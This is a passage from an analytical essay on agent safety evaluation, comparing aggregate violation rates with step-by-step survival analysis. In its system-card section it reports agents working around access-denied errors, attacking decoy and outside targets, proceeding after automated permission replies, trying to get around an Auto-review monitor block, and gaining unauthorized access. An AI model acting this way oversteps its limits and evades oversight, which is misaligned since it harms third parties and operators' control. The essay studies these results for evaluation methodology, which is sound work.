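|---|---|---|
| Too early | 41 | 28 |
| Exact step | 183 | 178 |
| Too late | 87 | 105 |

When GPT-4.1 named the wrong step, it was more than twice as likely to pick one after the error as one before it. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost four times as likely to do so. The late answers were a median of eight steps after the error. One likely reason is that a mistake's consequences are easier to notice than the mistake itself. Fan and colleagues also found that language models tend to label steps too favourably, and a judge that overlooks the first error will name a later one.

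*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* found the opposite bias in some newer models, which chose steps that were too early. Evaluators therefore can't correct every histogram by shifting it a fixed number of steps. They would have to measure their own judge's bias on a sample of similar runs, using replays or independent human labels and the same definition of failure.

Using the same judge for two agents doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of where they fail. The judge may tend to pick a later consequence of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. If one agent stops soon after a mistake and the other keeps working for fifty more steps, such a judge has many more late steps to choose from in the second agent's runs. The second agent could then seem to fail later even if both made their mistakes at the same step.

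## Whether step-by-step reporting should replace aggregate safety scores

The main safety results that developers publish for agents are aggregate metrics, such as the share of runs in which an agent broke a rule. They don't show where in a run the violations happened. Step-by-step reporting would also show how violations are distributed over steps and how many runs were still going at each step. The researchers who propose it want it published alongside the aggregate metrics, but there is also a case for replacing them.

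### What developers and evaluators publish now

A system card is the safety document that a developer releases with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains many tests of agents at work, and the table gives some of the results.

| What went wrong | Counted per | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent worked around a warning, such as an access-denied error | Run | 64% | 19% |
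| The agent attacked a decoy service outside its assignment | Run | 55.4% | 0% |
| The agent caused a harmful outcome in office software, such as an unauthorized payment | Task attempt | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Planted instructions hijacked the agent at least once in 15 attempts | Attack scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work | Task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

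None of these rates shows when in a run the violation happened. In the decoy test, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard security problems and checked whether they would attack the decoy instead, regardless of how many honest attempts had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in more than half of its runs. A breakdown by step would show whether it did this immediately or only after many failures.

The card also summarises tests by AISI, which put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked the user for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. These details give part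 of the sequence of events, but not how long Astra worked before it attacked.

Anthropic's headline results have a similar form. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares how often models refused malicious requests and how well they resisted planted instructions. Anthropic also compared refusal rates in coding and computer use for the earlier Mythos 5.1. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses immediately from one that refuses after doing half the work.

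METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also comes only from final results, and it measures capability rather than safety.

Two kinds of test in OpenAI's card come closer to step-by-step reporting. In one, an attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and OpenAI plots how often the model resists every attack as the number of attempts grows. This is a survival curve with attempts in place of steps. In the other, OpenAI started each run just after Auto-review, a second model that checks some of a coding agent's commands before they run, had blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. This test measures the risk at one kind of step, regardless of where that step would fall in a longer run.

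OpenAI already has much of the data needed for a fuller breakdown because it monitors the complete trajectories of all internal tool-using work with Astra.

### Proposals for reporting by step

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends publishing both a histogram of violations by step, with the tools or actions that triggered them, and the share of runs with any violation. It recommends the aggregate figure on the grounds that whole runs are the right unit for deciding whether to release an agent. Whether an agent causes harm usually depends on the completed piece of work.

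It also recommends measures of tail risk, which describe the worst runs instead of the average one. Suppose two agents each do 100 runs. One leaks a single record in each of 50 runs, and the other leaks 50 records in one run and none in the rest. Both average half a leaked record per run, but in their five worst runs the first agent averages one and the second averages ten. Neither the overall average nor a histogram of first violations would show this difference.

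A histogram has another weakness. If few runs reach step 30, a small number of violations there may represent a high risk. Survival analysis corrects for this by using the hazard at each step instead of the raw count. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of getting through step t without a violation is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t),

where n is the number of runs still under observation with no violation so far, and d is the number that have their first violation at that step.

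*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed gratification. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the game, or wait. If it waited to the end, it got two. About 17% of agents took the single marshmallow, and more than a third of these did so at the first step.

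The eight models had different hazard patterns. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant risk of giving in. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly gave in early. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk peaked near the start and again late in the game.

Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a regression for the hazard h at step t:

log(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + βx.

Here α_t lets the baseline risk differ at every step, and x is a feature of the run, such as the character the agent had to play. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in by 8.65, which would raise a 1% risk at a given step to about 8%. In a safety test, x could record whether the latest summary had dropped a rule. The regression would then compare runs with and without the rule at the same step, so that late compactions and late violations would not look related just because both come late.

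The game's rules allow the agent to take the marshmallow at any time, so the game is not a safety test. It also avoids a major difficulty of real tasks. Every run of the game lasts until the agent takes the marshmallow or reaches step 20, whereas real runs also end because the agent finishes, gives up or runs out of time.

The step of the first violation also doesn't show how much time a supervisor has to act. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the step at which the risk first becomes observable, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping the agent would prevent the harm. For example, an agent may learn at step 9 that outside contractors can read a shared folder, copy customer records into it at step 12, and send the contractors a link at step 15. If no contractor opens the folder before the link arrives, a supervisor can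 intervene at any point from step 9 to step 15.

Gu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to produce these labels for training a program that decides when to interrupt an agent. Averages of the two intervals would also be useful in a safety report. The last preventable step is especially hard to judge because it depends on what would have happened after an intervention that never took place.

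### A worked example with 200 runs

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent in 200 runs with a limit of 30 steps each. A run ends when the agent breaks a rule, finishes, gives up, or reaches the limit. The evaluator groups the steps into three blocks of ten.

| | Steps 1–10 | Steps 11–20 | Steps 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs still going at the start | 200 | 140 | 70 |
| First violations | 4 | 7 | 7 |
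| Runs that ended without a violation before the next block | 56 | 63 | – |
| Risk in the block | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.8% to 5.0% | 2.4% to 10.0% | 4.9% to 19.2% |
| Cumulative risk for a run that continues | 2% | 6.9% | 16.2% |

The aggregate metric is 18 violations in 200 runs, or 9%. The three blocks of steps had 4, 7 and 7 violations. The risk doubles from the second block to the third, because the same number of violations comes from half as many runs. A histogram of the counts would make the risk appear to level off after step 10.

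The evaluator multiplies the chances of getting through each block to get the chance of completing all 30 steps, which is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838. The risk for a full run is therefore about 16%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 24%.

Both 9% and 16% can be correct. If the agent's future tasks have the same mix of lengths as the test, about 9% of its runs will contain a violation. For a user whose tasks all take 30 steps, the figure is 16%, assuming the short runs in the test would have been as risky as the long ones had they continued.

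The calculation also treats every run that ended in a block as if it had lasted the whole block. If these runs ended halfway through on average, a standard correction counts each as half a run, which raises the risks in the first two blocks to 2.3% and 6.5% and the 30-step risk to about 18%. An evaluator who records the exact step at which each run ended doesn't need this correction.

### When runs end for reasons related to risk

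The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censoring is independent of risk. In the example, it assumes that the 119 runs that ended early without a violation would have been as likely to violate a rule later as the runs that continued. This assumption often fails for agents.

Easy tasks tend to finish first, so the later blocks may look riskier only because they contain harder tasks. The 16% would then overstate the risk of continuing with an easy task, though that risk may not be meaningful, since an agent that has finished tidying a folder at step 8 has nothing left to do at step 25.

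A safety monitor can bias the result in the other direction. Suppose it stopped 20 of the 63 runs that ended cleanly in the second block, each just before the agent would have broken a rule. Without the monitor, the block would have had 27 violations in 140 runs, a risk of 19% instead of 5%. The 5% figure is correct for the agent with its monitor, but it would badly mislead someone who planned to use the agent without one.

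Without any assumption about the missing steps, the data show only that the 30-step risk is between 9% (if none of the 119 runs would have led to a violation) and 68.5% (if all of them would have). The evaluator can narrow this range by recording why each run ended and letting some runs continue past the usual stopping point, where that is safe and work remains.

### The case for replacement

An aggregate score depends on how long the evaluator lets the agent work. With a limit of ten steps, the agent in the example would have a violation rate of 2% instead of 9%, although its behaviour would be the same. A developer could also halve the violation rate by giving the agent shorter tasks. Reporting the risk for each block of steps makes this kind of change visible.

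Step-by-step results also contain more information. Readers can calculate the aggregate score by adding up the violations in the table and dividing by 200, but they can't work out how many violations occurred in each block from the 9% aggregate alone. A company whose tasks take 20 steps could use the table to estimate that its risk of a violation is about 7%.

The breakdown can also help operators decide where to spend money on supervision. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. In the example, an operator would check up to 2,000 steps in the first block to catch 4 violations, and up to 700 in the last block to catch 7. A step checked in the last block is about five times as likely to reveal a violation as one checked in the first.

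Each of these advantages has limits. Publishing the step limit and the distribution of run lengths beside the aggregate score would reveal most changes in the test without labels for individual steps. Readers can calculate the number of runs with a violation from the table, but not the total harm, because the table counts only the first violation in each run and ignores its severity. The 7% estimate relies on the prefix assumption, which failed in all of Zhao's arithmetic experiments.

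The argument about supervision is the strongest of these, but it depends on why the risk rises. If violations happen after an agent loses track of a rule or fails an attempt, operators should increase supervision after those events, not at step 21. A breakdown by step can mislead operators if it leaves those events out.

### The case against replacement

People who decide whether to release an agent need to know how much total harm it is likely to do. OpenAI tried to predict this for GPT-5.4 Thinking by simulating deployment and recording, before release, how often it expected 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour to occur in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares such predictions with the assumption that the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at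 least 1.5.

Totals depend on run length, which is a reason to publish figures for each block of steps alongside the total, but not to replace it. If an operator expects 10,000 runs a month with the same lengths as in the example, about 900 will contain a violation. If every run instead lasts 30 steps, about 1,600 will. The operator needs the block figures to calculate these totals, but still needs the total, and information about how serious the violations are, to make the decision.

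What counts as a step also differs between scaffolds. Suppose one scaffold lets an agent combine two commands in a single step and another requires a separate step for each. The same work might take 10 steps with a 2% risk of a violation each in the first, and 20 steps with a 1% risk each in the second. The risk per step is twice as high in the first, but about 18% of runs contain a violation in both, so the aggregate score is better for comparing these agents.

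Evaluators could instead measure progress in tokens, tool calls or completed parts of the task, but each measure has its own distortions. Lining up runs at a shared event, as in OpenAI's Auto-review test, is often more useful because step 12 doesn't have to mean the same thing in every run. However, this method measures only the risk that follows that one event.

Serious violations may be too rare to divide into blocks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks for serious misalignment by Astra. Ten blocks would average about three flags each, and a count of three is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found only four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no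 others of similar severity. Four cases are too few to show where in a task such violations tend to occur.

Reporting by block also makes it harder to show that an agent is safe. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mentions a 0.1% limit on catastrophic events as a rule of thumb for high-risk uses. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit. To show the same for the third block alone, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs that reach step 21. If only 35% of runs get that far, as in the example, the evaluator has to start about 8,600 runs.

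When data are limited, evaluators can use wider blocks, publish a detailed timeline of each serious incident, or start extra runs from saved late states. They can also study the timing of minor violations. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for less serious misbehaviour in 13.62% of the simulated tasks, or about 7,400, which would be plenty for a breakdown by position. But minor and serious violations may occur at different points, so the timing of one is weak evidence about the timing of the other.

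The deployment simulation could provide such a breakdown with little extra labelling. OpenAI kept the earlier part of each real conversation and had Astra produce only the last turn, so OpenAI could group the flags by the length of the earlier conversation. However, a turn can contain several tool calls, so this grouping would not separate individual steps. Other models had also written much of the history, so the results would measure Astra's risk when it takes over at a given point, which may differ from its risk after doing all the earlier work itself.

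Labeling steps takes time and introduces errors, and judges often disagree about where an ordinary mistake began. A safety violation is usually easier to locate, and evaluators must already identify the runs with violations to calculate the aggregate score. If marking the step took 22 minutes per run, about as long as annotators spent on each failure in *AGENTRX*, the 18 violations in the example would take less than seven hours to mark. For a fixed rule, such as a ban on sending files outside the company, a program can record the step automatically. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends using such programs for fixed rules and checking language-model judges against people.

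Grouping steps into blocks can reduce the effect of small labelling errors. If violations are spread evenly within ten-step blocks, a label that is three steps off lands in the wrong block 30% of the time, and one that is eight steps off does so 80% of the time. Errors as large as eight steps would make a table like the one above unreliable, although the aggregate score could still be correct.

Developers could manipulate the reported positions. Adding a harmless step after every real one would halve the risk per step without preventing any violations. Combining several actions into one step would give violations earlier step numbers. If regulators looked mainly at the first ten steps, developers would have a reason to make those steps safe and neglect the rest.

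Aggregate scores can also be manipulated, for example by lowering the step limit. Publishing both aggregate and step-by-step results makes either kind of manipulation easier to detect, because padding a task with harmless steps doesn't change the aggregate, and lowering the step limit doesn't change the risk in the first block.

The objections about total harm and manipulation are reasons not to replace aggregate scores, but they don't count against adding a step-by-step breakdown. Rare events and labelling costs limit how detailed that breakdown can be. Differences between scaffolds are a reason not to rank agents by their risk at a given step number, though evaluators can still use step numbers to study one agent in one scaffold.

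### The minimum that each kind of report would need

If the aggregate remains the main result, a report needs at least the number of runs with a violation, the total number of runs, a confidence interval and a count of violations by severity. It also needs the step limit, the distribution of run lengths and the versions of the model and scaffold. All of this can be reported without labelling individual steps. In the example, the main entry would be 18 violations in 200 runs (9%, with an interval of 5.8% to 13.8%), with a limit of 30 steps and 35% of runs going past step 20.

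If risks by step replace the aggregate score, the report needs to define a step. For each block of steps, it must give the number of runs still going at the start, the number of first violations and a confidence interval for the risk. It must also give the number of runs that ended for other reasons, broken down by reason, because a finished task, a step limit and an intervention by a monitor have different implications for the missing steps. Readers can't estimate total harm unless the report also includes later violations and severity. If people or language models identified the step where each violation occurred, the report should include their error rate on a sample and whether they tend to choose steps that are too early or too late.

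A report that combines aggregate and step-by-step results needs only the aggregate score, its supporting figures and one table. For each block of steps, the table shows how many runs were still going, how many had their first violation and how many ended for other reasons. If there are too few violations to fill the table, a timeline of each one can replace it, showing when the risk became visible, when the agent broke the rule and when it was too late to prevent the harm.
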